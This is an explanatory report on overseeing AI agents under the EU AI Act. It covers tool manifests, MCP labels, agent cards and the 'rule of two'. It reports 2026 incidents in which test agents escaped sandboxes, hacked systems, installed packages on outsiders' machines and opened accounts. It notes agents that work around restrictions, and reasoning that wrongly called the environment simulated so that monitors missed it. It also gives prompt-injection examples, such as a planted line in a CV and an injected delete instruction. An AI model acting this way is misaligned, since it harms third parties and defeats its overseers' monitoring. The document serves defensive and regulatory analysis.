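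When Anthropic ran new monitors over the old transcripts, those that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning wrongly described the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks network connections would not rely on the agent's description of its environment.

### What carries over to ordinary agents

Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the hacking cases is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. It also found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three cases it examined in depth. In a simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models. These are good reasons not to expect the office assistant to break into a company.

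Even so, the PyPI case provides real examples of the risks of two changes to the assistant. An agent opened accounts that its developer learned about only by going through old records, which could easily happen with change 3. The 15 systems that installed the package belonged to people outside the test, and with change 2, an office assistant looking for a useful package could make the same mistake.

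The website cases are closer to everyday office work. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that when a restriction blocks a task, Claude works around it instead of stopping. An assistant that cannot open a locked file might also try to get around the lock.

### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Other EU laws still apply to this work. The exemption lets developers experiment without first meeting the requirements for a finished product, which makes sense as long as the experiment affects nobody outside it.

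The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines this as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether it meets the Act's requirements. A hospital trial of diagnostic software would be an example. Read literally, the definition does not fit an agent that leaves a simulation by accident, because nobody set out to test it in the real world. Oddly, a developer that plans a real-world test may therefore face more duties than one that fails to contain a laboratory test.

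Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the 2026 incidents. Constantin reports the view that the exemption places testing outside the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation and thinks applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

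Both positions have some support in the Act, but the exemption's wording makes it hard to deny the exemption to a model that never reaches the market. The case for exempting a model already on sale is weaker. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market when its agents copied Hugging Face's data, the testing did not take place "before" release. The same applies to Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released in 2025, although one false tip is far from a systemic risk.

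The Commission could also avoid much of the dispute by asking about released models. Under the EU's code of practice, a serious incident involving a similar model can be a reason to update a model's risk report. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have to reconsider their reports on models already released, even if the tests were exempt.

### The Commission's inquiries in December 2026

The AI Office first asked providers of the most advanced models for information about external evaluation, monitoring and security, including whether their test environments can contain the models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Euronews.

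In November, the Commission sent the two companies further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies, and Stanciuc reports that a decision could slip to January. The people who described the plans to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, a point on which the lawyers disagree.

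Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when the company's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, another public software registry.

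## What model providers can see of their customers' tools and accounts

In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents themselves and held the records of what the agents did, yet Anthropic took months to notice its first intrusions. A model provider has much less information when a customer runs the agent, because the accounts, and often the tools, are on other companies' computers.

### One tool call and who can see it

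Suppose the employer has connected the applicant database to the office assistant, and a personnel officer asks it to "close the records with a score under 40". The software company runs the harness and sends requests directly to the model provider. The assistant has already searched the database and found that record 4471 matches. The next tool call goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. One of them has the name "update_record" and the description "Changes a field in a record".
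2. The model asks to use this tool on record 4471 and set the status to "closed".
3. The harness adds the login token for the database, which the model does not need to see, and sends the command.
4. The database checks what the login permits and changes the status. Because of the way the employer has set it up, it also emails the applicant a rejection.
5. The database returns the word "success", which the harness passes on to the model.

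When a model helps reject a job applicant, the provider's records may show only that an agent closed a record with a low score. The same tool call could have closed an old repair request.

| | Model provider | Software company | Employer | Database supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's name, description and arguments | Yes | Yes | If the software company supplies logs | Only the command it receives |
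| The login's permissions | Usually not | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| That record 4471 is a job application | If the text reveals it | If the text reveals it | Yes | Probably |
| The rejection email | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The employer can see the consequences best, if someone checks. The model provider's one advantage is that the list in step 1 usually includes tools the agent has not used yet, so the provider could notice a new tool before the agent first calls it, unless the harness sends only the tools that seem relevant to the task.

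### Arrangements that hide more

Many companies buy access to a model from a cloud company that resells it. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that these customers have a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the model provider. Depending on the arrangement, the cloud company may also be able to examine the customers' requests when the model provider cannot. CERRE (2025) argues that cloud platforms could be pivotal for monitoring risks, although the AI Act barely considers them.

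If the model's weights are public, the software company can run the model on its own computers, and the provider receives no requests. Other customers use the provider's computers under contracts that forbid the provider from keeping their data. The provider can then check requests automatically while processing them, but it cannot review them later. Anthropic found its fourth hacking case by searching old transcripts again, which it could not have done if it had deleted them.

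A provider can learn little about what an agent is doing from the name of a general-purpose tool. A tool called "run_code" has the same name whether the agent uses it to convert a file or install a package. The arguments may contain the whole command, but if the agent runs a script it saved earlier, they may contain only the script's file name. Stein found that general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, and expects lists of tools to become less informative if the trend continues.

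Agents also spread their work over many requests. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's software into one session. An agent might summarise applicants' files in one request and send a document to an outside address in another. Each request could look ordinary, and only someone who connected them would see the leak.

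The requests may even go to different providers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agent products and found that nine let users choose between models from several companies. Schnurr describes a financial adviser made up of separate agents for data analysis, trading and risk, each able to run on its own model. If those models came from different companies, no provider would see the whole transaction.

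### What Anthropic learned from a million tool calls

To find out how customers use agents, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. The calls came from its public API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to its models. Claude read each call in context and rated its risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10. It also judged whether the agent had safeguards and whether a person was involved.

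About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

These results are reassuring about typical use, but Anthropic could not compare them with what happened outside the API. It cannot tell whether a trade that an agent orders takes place, and it believes that many of the most dangerous-looking calls were security tests. The figures for human involvement could be too high, because Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none, or too low, because some customers may have staff who review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

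Privacy protections limit the study further. Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying data themselves, and their system left out any group of similar calls that came from too few calls or customers. This is a sensible way to protect customers, but it makes the method poor at finding something new. Suppose that one call in a million opens an account with an outside service. The expected number in the sample is about one, and the chance that the sample contains none is:

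(1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>998,481</sup> ≈ 0.37

Even if the sample contained such a call, the system would leave it out of the results as too rare. A provider would have to search all its traffic to find agents opening accounts.

Anthropic can see much more in Claude Code, its own programming agent, because it can follow a session from start to finish. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users used fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience used it in more than 40%. A risk judgment that relied on step-by-step approval would not hold for those automatic sessions, even though nobody had added a tool. Experienced users still supervised the agent, however, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

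A newer Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It also covers only Anthropic's own product, so it does not fill the gap in what the company knows about agents its customers build.

### What outsiders can find out

Deployers, by contrast, know their own tools but often cannot find out what the developer tested. Staufer and colleagues searched public sources available by the end of 2025 for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 products. Eight of these concerned safety, such as the results of internal tests and whether an outside body had tested the agent. The researchers found nothing for 135 of the resulting 240 safety entries (56%). The share missing was highest for agents that automate business processes (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%).

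Only four products had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. An employer who read only about the model would not learn how it behaves with a particular set of tools. The index measures disclosure rather than the amount of testing, because developers may have run tests they did not publish, and only four developers gave the researchers substantive comments.

HubSpot, which sells business software, lets its customers build agents from templates. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use these agents, and that customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Each has information that the other would need to judge the whole agent.

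Public collections of tools can be studied without relying on model providers or their customers. Stein started with 73,338 possible MCP servers, mostly from the software platform GitHub, and used an AI model to narrow them to 19,388 genuine ones with clearly described tools. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, which matters to financial regulators. Such collections can also give early warning of tools that providers later build into their assistants. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its assistant and eight months before OpenAI did.

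This method requires no private data, but it shows only which tools exist and roughly how popular they are. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. The method misses private tools and the ready-made connectors that users switch on inside a chatbot. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, so the study could not detect a tool that later gained new powers. The method would stop working if agents began to write their own tools whenever they needed them, as some of the agents in the experiments already do.

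### Who would notice the four changes

The employer knows about change 1, because it connected the applicant database. The software company can probably see the new connection in its harness, and the model provider may see a new tool in the list. Either company could guess what the employer connected from a tool name like "search_applicants", but if the name were "update_record", they would have to work it out from the conversations.

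With change 2, the model provider may see more than the employer, because the command that installs the package can appear in the arguments of a tool call. The employer sees only that an old file has opened correctly. But neither can tell from the command what the package will do.

The account in change 3 is even easier for an employer to miss, because it does not appear in the employer's own list of accounts. The assistant opens it by filling in a form on the transcription service's website, and the model provider may process every word the assistant types, possibly including the password. The transcription service has a record of the account but may treat it as one opened by a person. Six of the 30 products in the index identify themselves to websites as ordinary browsers.

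In change 4, a new function for deleting files may appear in thousands of customers' tool lists in the same week. A model provider that compared those lists would have a good chance of noticing, whereas a single employer would notice only if it were checking its own connector. The provider would still not know which employers' logins permit deletion.

### Which way information has to flow under the AI Act

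The AI Act does little to bring these partial views together. CERRE finds that a company that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider, and considers it unsettled whether providers must monitor what customers do with their systems. It notes that even a provider with few customers may know little about how they use its system.

The duties to cooperate in Article 25(2) and 25(4) of the EU AI Act fall mostly on the original provider and the suppliers of tools, services and components, who must help the provider of a high-risk system comply. Neither paragraph requires that provider to tell them when it connects another tool.

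The original provider might learn of a high-risk system indirectly, because a company that becomes the provider of such a system must normally register it in an EU database. But the original provider would have to search the database, and an employer that does not realise it has become a provider will not register its system.

For the recruitment version of the assistant, the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires could deal with change 4 by requiring the file-storage supplier to give notice before it adds a delete function. This would work if the software company had built the connector into its product, but if the employer added it, there might be no contract between the software company and the storage supplier.

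The requirement for a written agreement is a poor fit for services that an agent finds during a task. Schnurr notes that the operator of a web service may not know that a high-risk system is using it, because the agent connects to the service only while running. Getting an agreement from every such operator would be very difficult. Schnurr leaves open whether these services are exempt. The Act exempts tools under a free and open-source licence (unless they are general-purpose models), but a website that anyone can use for free usually has no such licence.

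*Recital 88* of the Act supports a narrower reading. It describes tools and components that the provider incorporates into its system, for purposes such as training, testing or integration into other software. This description fits a search service that the software company chose and built in, but not a transcription service that the assistant found by itself. The narrower reading would spare website operators an unworkable duty but leave the provider without a right to information about a service that may affect its system.

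The exemption for open-source tools has a similar drawback. Many tools on GitHub probably qualify for it, and these are among the easiest for an agent or an employer to add. The exemption is reasonable because a volunteer who publishes a free tool cannot be expected to answer questions from every company that uses it, but it leaves those companies to examine the tool without help.

The Act's preamble does not make clear whether a general-purpose provider that is released from Article 25(2) because it has forbidden high-risk uses must still cooperate under Article 25(4). Under the passage reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 85*, providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely with providers of high-risk systems "unless provided otherwise under this Regulation". A provider could argue that its release from Article 25(2) is such an exception, while its customer could reply that the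 release applies only to Article 25(2).

Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk systems if their duties seem uncertain or excessive. That could deprive hospitals, for instance, of useful software. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which would particularly help small companies that cannot negotiate with a large supplier.

### Identifiers, logs and reports

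Anthropic cites 2024 work by Alan Chan and colleagues that assessed three ways to make agents more visible: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier lets a website or other service recognise that it is dealing with an agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that attached a cryptographic signature to each request, which the website checks against a key that OpenAI has published. Seven of the 30 products published stable names and network addresses, which also help websites to recognise them.

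With a signature, the transcription service in change 3 could recognise the agent and ask for a person's confirmation before opening an account. But the signature proves only which product sent the request, not which employer the agent works for or what it may agree to on the employer's behalf. Adding the employer's name would let the service contact the employer, but it would also let websites track what each employer's agents do.

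Developers may also have commercial reasons not to identify their agents, because websites can block agents they recognise. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant. The comparison is weaker when an agent opens accounts, because a human assistant who opened them could be asked to explain.

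Activity logs would help the employer more directly. A full log of the applicant database would contain names, scores and rejections, so a leak could do harm. A shorter log could leave those details in the database and record only the time, account, tool and kind of effect. For record 4471, it might read "personnel account, record changed, email sent to outside person". That entry describes the effect better than the model provider's complete transcript does, without including the applicant's personal details.

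Many employers could not produce such a log today. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Ten showed detailed records of the agent's actions. Vendors of the other products would have to add such records, and someone at the employer would have to read them.

Deployers could also report new tools to the model provider, but the volume would be a problem. At the rate PromptArmor measured, if 100,000 employers with ten connectors each reported every connector that changed, the provider would receive about 370,000 reports in six weeks. Most would be about trivial edits. Reporting only a few kinds of change, such as a first tool that can spend money, delete files or open accounts, would be more practical.

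Confidentiality is a more serious objection. A list of an employer's tools and permissions reveals which suppliers it uses and perhaps what it plans to do, and would be valuable to an attacker. The software company also has reason for caution because its model provider may sell a competing office assistant, and reports on how customers use the product would help the provider compete.

CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) proposes passing information only between companies that already have a contract with each other. Some of it would be public, some confidential, and the most sensitive material would go only to regulators. Under this proposal, the employer could tell the software company which tools it had connected, and the software company could tell the model provider how many of its customers use payment tools, without naming those customers. These totals would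 be enough to show that spending by agents had become common, but the model provider would still have to ask the software company for help to investigate a particular agent.

### Whether the deployer should carry the duty

CERRE wants responsibility to follow the companies best placed to manage the risk, and has argued that agents shift much of the risk to choices made in deployment. For much of what an agent does, the deployer is best placed. An employer that connects an agent to its applicant database, for example, knows whose applications the database holds and can disconnect it within minutes. If the employer monitors the agent, the model provider also has less reason to read its customers' private data.

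The AI Act follows this approach in part. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and inform the provider where relevant to the provider's own monitoring. But these duties don't apply to an employer using an ordinary assistant, who is the most likely to turn a low-risk system into a high-risk one without realising it.

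A duty on deployers alone would also miss much of what happens in changes 2, 3 and 4, which other companies may see earlier or more clearly. An employer with a few hundred staff may have nobody who can judge whether a package is safe, and it sees only its own assistant. If a harmful connector update caused one strange deletion at each of 500 employers, each might assume its own staff had made a mistake.

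The software company seems better placed to bring the information together. It has contracts with both the employer and the model provider, its harness handles every tool call, and it can compare customers without knowing what is in their files. If a connector began deleting files, the company could tell all its customers and block the new function until each employer agreed to it. The employer would still have to tell the software company what its login permits and who the records are about, because the company cannot reliably determine either from the harness.

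## Tool manifests and agent cards as evidence for assessing again

Whether an agent needs a new assessment depends on what has changed since the last one. The software company behind the office assistant already receives much of this information, because each connected service sends the harness a machine-readable list of the tools it offers. These lists and the harness's built-in tools form the agent's tool manifest. The company can store the manifest at the first assessment and automatically compare later manifests with it. Agents that take on work for other agents publish a similar description of themselves, called an agent card.

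### How MCP lists and labels tools

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer software, so most companies would be comparing lists in MCP's format. The harness sends each server a request called "tools/list" and receives one entry per tool. An invented entry from a file-storage connector might look like this:

```json
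{
  "name": "search_files",
  "description": "Finds files by name or content.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["query"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The language model chooses a tool by its name, description and expected inputs, and cannot see the code behind them. The annotations are optional labels. A March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four that describe a tool's behaviour, and what a client (here, the harness) should assume if one is missing:

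| Label | What it tells the client | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool only reads | Assume it can change things |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes can destroy something, rather than only add to it | Assume they can |
| idempotentHint | Whether it is safe to repeat the same call | Assume it is not |
| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside people or systems | Assume it does |

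A server can declare that it will announce changes to its tool list. Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, it should then notify every client that has opened a listening stream and asked for such notices. The sample notice in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), from the previous version of the specification, contains only the fact that the list has changed, so the client has to request the list again and work out what changed.

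Since July, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each list must also include how long, in milliseconds, clients may treat a saved copy as fresh. If a storage company sets this to 86,400,000, a harness that does not listen for notices may use a list that is up to a day old. This does little harm when the company adds a tool, since the model cannot choose a tool that is missing from its list. It matters more when the company changes what an existing tool does, because the assistant keeps calling the tool based on the old description.

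The list can also depend on the login. A server may show five tools to an account that can only read and twelve to an administrator. To find out what the assistant can do at a particular employer, the software company has to request the list with that employer's login, because the server might show fewer tools to a test account.

### What an agent card contains

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard way for one agent to pass work to another. For example, the office assistant might ask a recruitment platform's agent to arrange interviews. It would first read that agent's card, which the platform publishes at a standard location on its website. This invented card leaves out the fields for file formats and optional features:

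```json
{
  "name": "Interview Scheduler",
  "description": "Arranges job interviews.",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "(the agent's address)",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "securitySchemes": {
    "login": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
  "skills": [{
    "id": "book-interview",
    "name": "Book an interview",
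    "description": "Finds a free time and invites the candidate.",
    "tags": ["calendar", "recruitment"]
  }],
  "signatures": [{
    "protected": "(signing method and key)",
    "signature": "(signature)"
  }]
}
```

An agent card lists the agent's skills, the address and protocol for reaching it, and the kind of login it requires. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept" and does not require the card to be signed.

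Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* how agent cards are signed. The platform puts the card into a standard form, with fixed spacing and field order, and signs the result with a private key. The assistant's harness puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the card since it was signed. Both signing and checking are optional. Without them, an attacker could send the assistant's requests to a different computer, remove a login requirement, or advertise abilities the agent lacks, according to AG2's developer guide *Card Signing*.

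A valid signature proves only that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this card. If the software company knows that the key belongs to the recruitment platform, it knows who signed the card, but not whether the agent behaves as described. Ghumare advises deciding separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

Even a truthful card gives little evidence of whether an agent has changed. According to a copy of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents are meant to cooperate without access to each other's internals. The platform could give its scheduler a payment tool or a different model without changing the card. Many cards are also badly made. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations that publish a card, but a client that follows the standard could read the cards of only ten. It is still worth comparing a stored card with the current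 one, mainly to notice a new address, a weaker login or an added skill.

### Storing and comparing the manifest

The comparison uses fingerprints, also called hashes. A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and for practical purposes any change to the text gives a different one. The software company could proceed as follows:

1. At the first assessment, it stores the full entry for every tool, including those built into the harness, and records which server and login each entry came from.
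2. It puts each entry into a standard form and calculates its fingerprint.
3. Every day, and whenever a server announces a change, it requests the lists again with the same login and calculates new fingerprints.
4. It matches the entries by server and tool name, since two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and sorts them into unchanged, altered, added and removed.
5. It scores the whole present set of tools, including the unchanged ones.

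Suppose that the file-storage connector had two tools when the company assessed the assistant. A later comparison might give this result, with invented and shortened fingerprints:

| Tool | Assessed | Present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_files | 7c1e | 7c1e | Unchanged |
| get_file | 94b0 | d27a | Altered |
| delete_file | – | 51f8 | Added |

The new tool is change 4 to the office assistant, in which a connector gains the ability to delete. The altered entry needs a closer look because a fingerprint does not show how important a change is. The supplier may have corrected a spelling mistake, or it may have extended the description from "Returns the text of a file" to "Returns the text of a file and a public link to it".

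Separate fingerprints for the description, the inputs and the labels would help the company decide what to read first. A tool that loses its read-only label should be near the top of the list. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a blog post from a small software project, describes plans for an alert of this kind. The company still has to check edits to descriptions, because the model reads them and a hostile supplier could hide instructions there. Removed tools can matter too. If the assistant loses a tool for getting a manager's confirmation before each deletion, it may delete files another way.

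### The rule of two

The score has to cover the whole set because a tool's risk depends on the tools around it. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, has adopted a simple test for this in its guidance. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) traces the "rule of 2" to a 2021 rule for web browsers that others later adapted for agents. It concerns three properties:

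- The agent processes input that may contain an attack, such as emails from strangers.
- It can reach sensitive information.
- It acts automatically, inside or outside the organisation.

An agent may do any two of the following, but should not do all three without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take external actions such as sending messages. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, gives the example of an agent that reads any incoming email, has unrestricted access to the user's sensitive files and sends replies by itself. A stranger could email it to ask for a confidential file and receive the file in the reply.

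To apply the rule to a manifest, the company gives each tool *i* three values, *u*<sub>i</sub> for untrusted input, *s*<sub>i</sub> for sensitive data and *a*<sub>i</sub> for action without approval. Each value is 1 if the tool has the property and 0 if it does not. The score of the whole set is:

R = max(*u*<sub>i</sub>) + max(*s*<sub>i</sub>) + max(*a*<sub>i</sub>)

A set with R = 3 breaks the rule. Suppose that the company assessed the office assistant with 12 tools, at an employer whose calendar and documents contained only text written by staff. The code workspace had no internet access. The employer then adds three tools, including a search of its applicant database (change 1):

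| Tools | Number | Untrusted input | Sensitive data | Acts without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Document search and reading | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Email drafting | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code workspace | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Assessed set (R = 2)** | **12** | **0** | **1** | **1** |
| Applicant search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Staff directory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List of meeting rooms | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
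| **Present set (R = 3)** | **15** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

The assistant could already read the company's salary bands and send meeting invitations. The applicant search can only read, but it exposes the assistant to text written by outsiders, which was all that was missing for an attack. An applicant could now hide a line in a CV telling the assistant to copy the salary bands into a meeting invitation and send it to them.

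MCP's labels would not have shown this. The supplier could truthfully label the search read-only and confined to a closed database, which would make it look like one of the safest tools in the manifest. MCP has no label for sensitive data. The March post lists a draft proposal by GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity labels, but for now the software company has to assign the three values itself.

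Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, tested a similar attack on a note-taking program. A user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one, and the list contained an instruction to delete another. Four inexpensive models deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs. A fifth never did, so a better choice of model can help, but the instruction always arrived through a read-only tool.

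The AEPD's three permitted pairs suggest three changes the employer could make. The employer could have a person approve each calendar entry and each change the code workspace makes. It could let the assistant see only input that someone has made safe, such as appointment times from a fixed form. It could also keep sensitive data away from the assistant, but then the assistant couldn't handle the applications, which are themselves personal data.

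The post from Model Context Protocol uses a related test, the "lethal trifecta" described by the software developer Simon Willison, whose third property is the ability to communicate with outsiders. The AEPD's version is broader, since deleting a file counts as an action even if no data leaves the office. Willison (2025), in *MCP Colors*, also reports a simpler scheme by Tim Kellogg, which marks tools red if they bring in untrusted content and blue if they can take a critical action. The agent avoids using both colours together. This scheme would flag the applicant search as soon as it was added alongside the calendar, whatever documents the assistant could read.

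An agent can score low and still be unsafe. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum focused on cybersecurity and a starting point for analysis. It adds that data protection also requires data to be accurate, unbiased and limited to what is necessary. An assistant that only reads and ranks applications would score 2 but could still treat older applicants unfairly.

### Why single checks miss combinations

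The number of possible groups of three tools grows much faster than the number of tools. For *n* tools it is:

*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) / 6

Twelve tools form 220 groups of three, and fifteen form 455. An assessor who examines each of the three new tools by itself leaves the 235 new groups unexamined. The rule of two avoids most of the work of examining them. Someone only has to assign three values to each tool, and a program can then score the whole set at once, however many groups it contains.

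That shortcut works only for dangers that the three properties describe. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) used automated analysis to look for security flaws in 90,200 tools on 10,121 MCP servers. In one case, an agent gets around a restriction by writing a file with one tool and running it with another. In a second case, a browser tool's ordinary functions for visiting a page, clicking and uploading combine to disclose a private file. The analysis reported 27,123 findings. The researchers examined 150 of them by hand and confirmed 124 in a test environment, but could not confirm the other 26. Many of the reported findings are therefore probably real.

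An assessor could use the score to reject the worst sets quickly and then test a few likely sequences by hand. For the office assistant, these would include reading a CV and then sending an invitation.

### Missing, false and outdated entries

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 servers and found that 58.8% had no labels. Each server that had tools labelled either all of them or none. A company that follows the cautious defaults has to treat every unlabelled tool as possibly destructive, even if it only looks up the weather.

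A label can also be present but uninformative. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded the labels of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry. For 52.8% of these tools, the server had set the destructive label but also labelled the tool read-only, which makes the destructive label meaningless. Excluding one publisher that accounted for many of these cases lowers the share to 26.0%.

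To find out how often descriptions are wrong, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them. They write Φ for what a tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, and call a tool inconsistent if:

Φ<sub>claimed</sub> ≠ Φ<sub>actual</sub>, or Ψ<sub>actual</sub> ⊄ Ψ<sub>claimed</sub>

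Shi and colleagues count a tool's description and code as mismatched when the tool does a different job from the one described or has an effect that the description leaves out. In one of their examples, a tool that "searches local files by name" also uploads each search to a remote server. In another, it opens the folder to every user of the computer before searching. They had a language model judge each pair of description and code twice, asking once whether the two matched and once whether they did not, and used a further prompt to settle disagreements.

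Shi and colleagues found inconsistencies between description and code in 9.93% of the tools. A small share of servers accounted for most of them, so among assistants with 15 tools, many would have none and a few would have several, rather than the one or two each that an even spread would give. The figure overstates the danger because the most common fault was a description that promised more than the tool could do. A tool that falsely claims to search cloud storage is a nuisance, but one that secretly uploads searches could expose applicants' names. Shi and colleagues attribute some of the faults to deliberate deception and others to neglect, as when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the description.

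Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for an attack that changes a tool after a user has approved it. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), the work that defined the attack did not measure it on a large scale. PromptArmor's count of altered connectors does not provide that measurement, because a supplier can change a tool's behaviour while its entry, and therefore its fingerprint, stays the same.

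Despite these faults, labels could prevent much harm if applications used them. Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with 25 open-source applications that run agents. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run by default without a person's approval. If every application asked for approval unless a label marked the tool as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs would involve destructive tools that their servers had mislabelled as read-only or non-destructive.

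The drawback is that applications would interrupt users much more often. For tools that looked destructive but turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who click through that many requests may stop reading them. Most applications now avoid these interruptions by ignoring the label. Marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 applications and developer kits that Yao and colleagues examined.

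### New abilities without a new entry

An accurate, current manifest can still miss a change, because a single entry covers everything the assistant does with a general-purpose tool such as a browser or a command line. Suppose the employer gives the code workspace internet access, and the assistant opens an account with a transcription service (change 3). The workspace's entry is still "run_code" with the same description, so every fingerprint matches. The score also stays the same unless somebody remembers that the workspace can now bring in text from strangers. Installing a software package (change 2) doesn't change the manifest either, even if the package can send email.

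Change 1 normally adds an entry. But if the assistant already has a general tool for querying databases, an administrator can connect the applicant records without adding one, by giving that tool's login wider access. Change 4 appears only if the storage supplier declares the delete function. The comparison is therefore most reliable for additions that an honest supplier has described, and least reliable for what the assistant does with a general-purpose tool.

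According to Nannini and colleagues, a provider's basic task under EU law is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. A manifest covers only some of the external actions and connected systems. It does not show that the assistant sends recordings to another company, or that the people in a database are job applicants. The provider would have to add these facts by hand.

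The manifest may also become harder to compare. According to the Model Context Protocol project, a group working on MCP's labels lists as an open question whether the protocol should allow labels that change from one call to the next. Such labels could be more accurate for a command line, which is harmless when it lists files and destructive when it erases them. But a stored copy of the manifest would no longer show how the server labelled the calls the assistant made.

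### Pinned versions and trusted registries

One way to keep a tool from changing is to pin it, which means using only the exact version that the company tested. This works well for a tool that runs on the employer's own computers, because the company can fingerprint the code as well as the description. Pinning a remote tool is much harder. The employer can pin the file-storage connector only if the supplier keeps old versions running, and it has to trust the supplier not to alter them. A pinned tool also misses security fixes, so the company needs to test and adopt new versions regularly.

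A registry could check tools for everyone who uses them. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries compare a tool's description with its code before listing it. Checking each tool once would take less work than having thousands of employers do it, and most employers cannot see the code anyway. However, the registry would have to repeat the check for every new version, and it cannot be sure that a remote server runs the published code.

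An entry in the official MCP registry is not evidence of such a check, since Yao and colleagues drew their destructive tools, including those with false labels, from that registry. Ghumare finds no standard registry for agent cards, so each company has to build or buy its own catalogue of trusted agents.

### Logs of calls and enforced permissions

Logs show what an agent did, regardless of what its manifest contained. The MCP specification recommends that clients log tool use, and the software company could compare these logs with records from the systems the tools act on. If the storage service recorded a deletion one second after the assistant called a "read-only" tool, the label would be false. For general-purpose tools, a log of network connections is more useful than a log of calls because it would show the workspace contacting a transcription service for the first time, the earliest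 sign of change 3.

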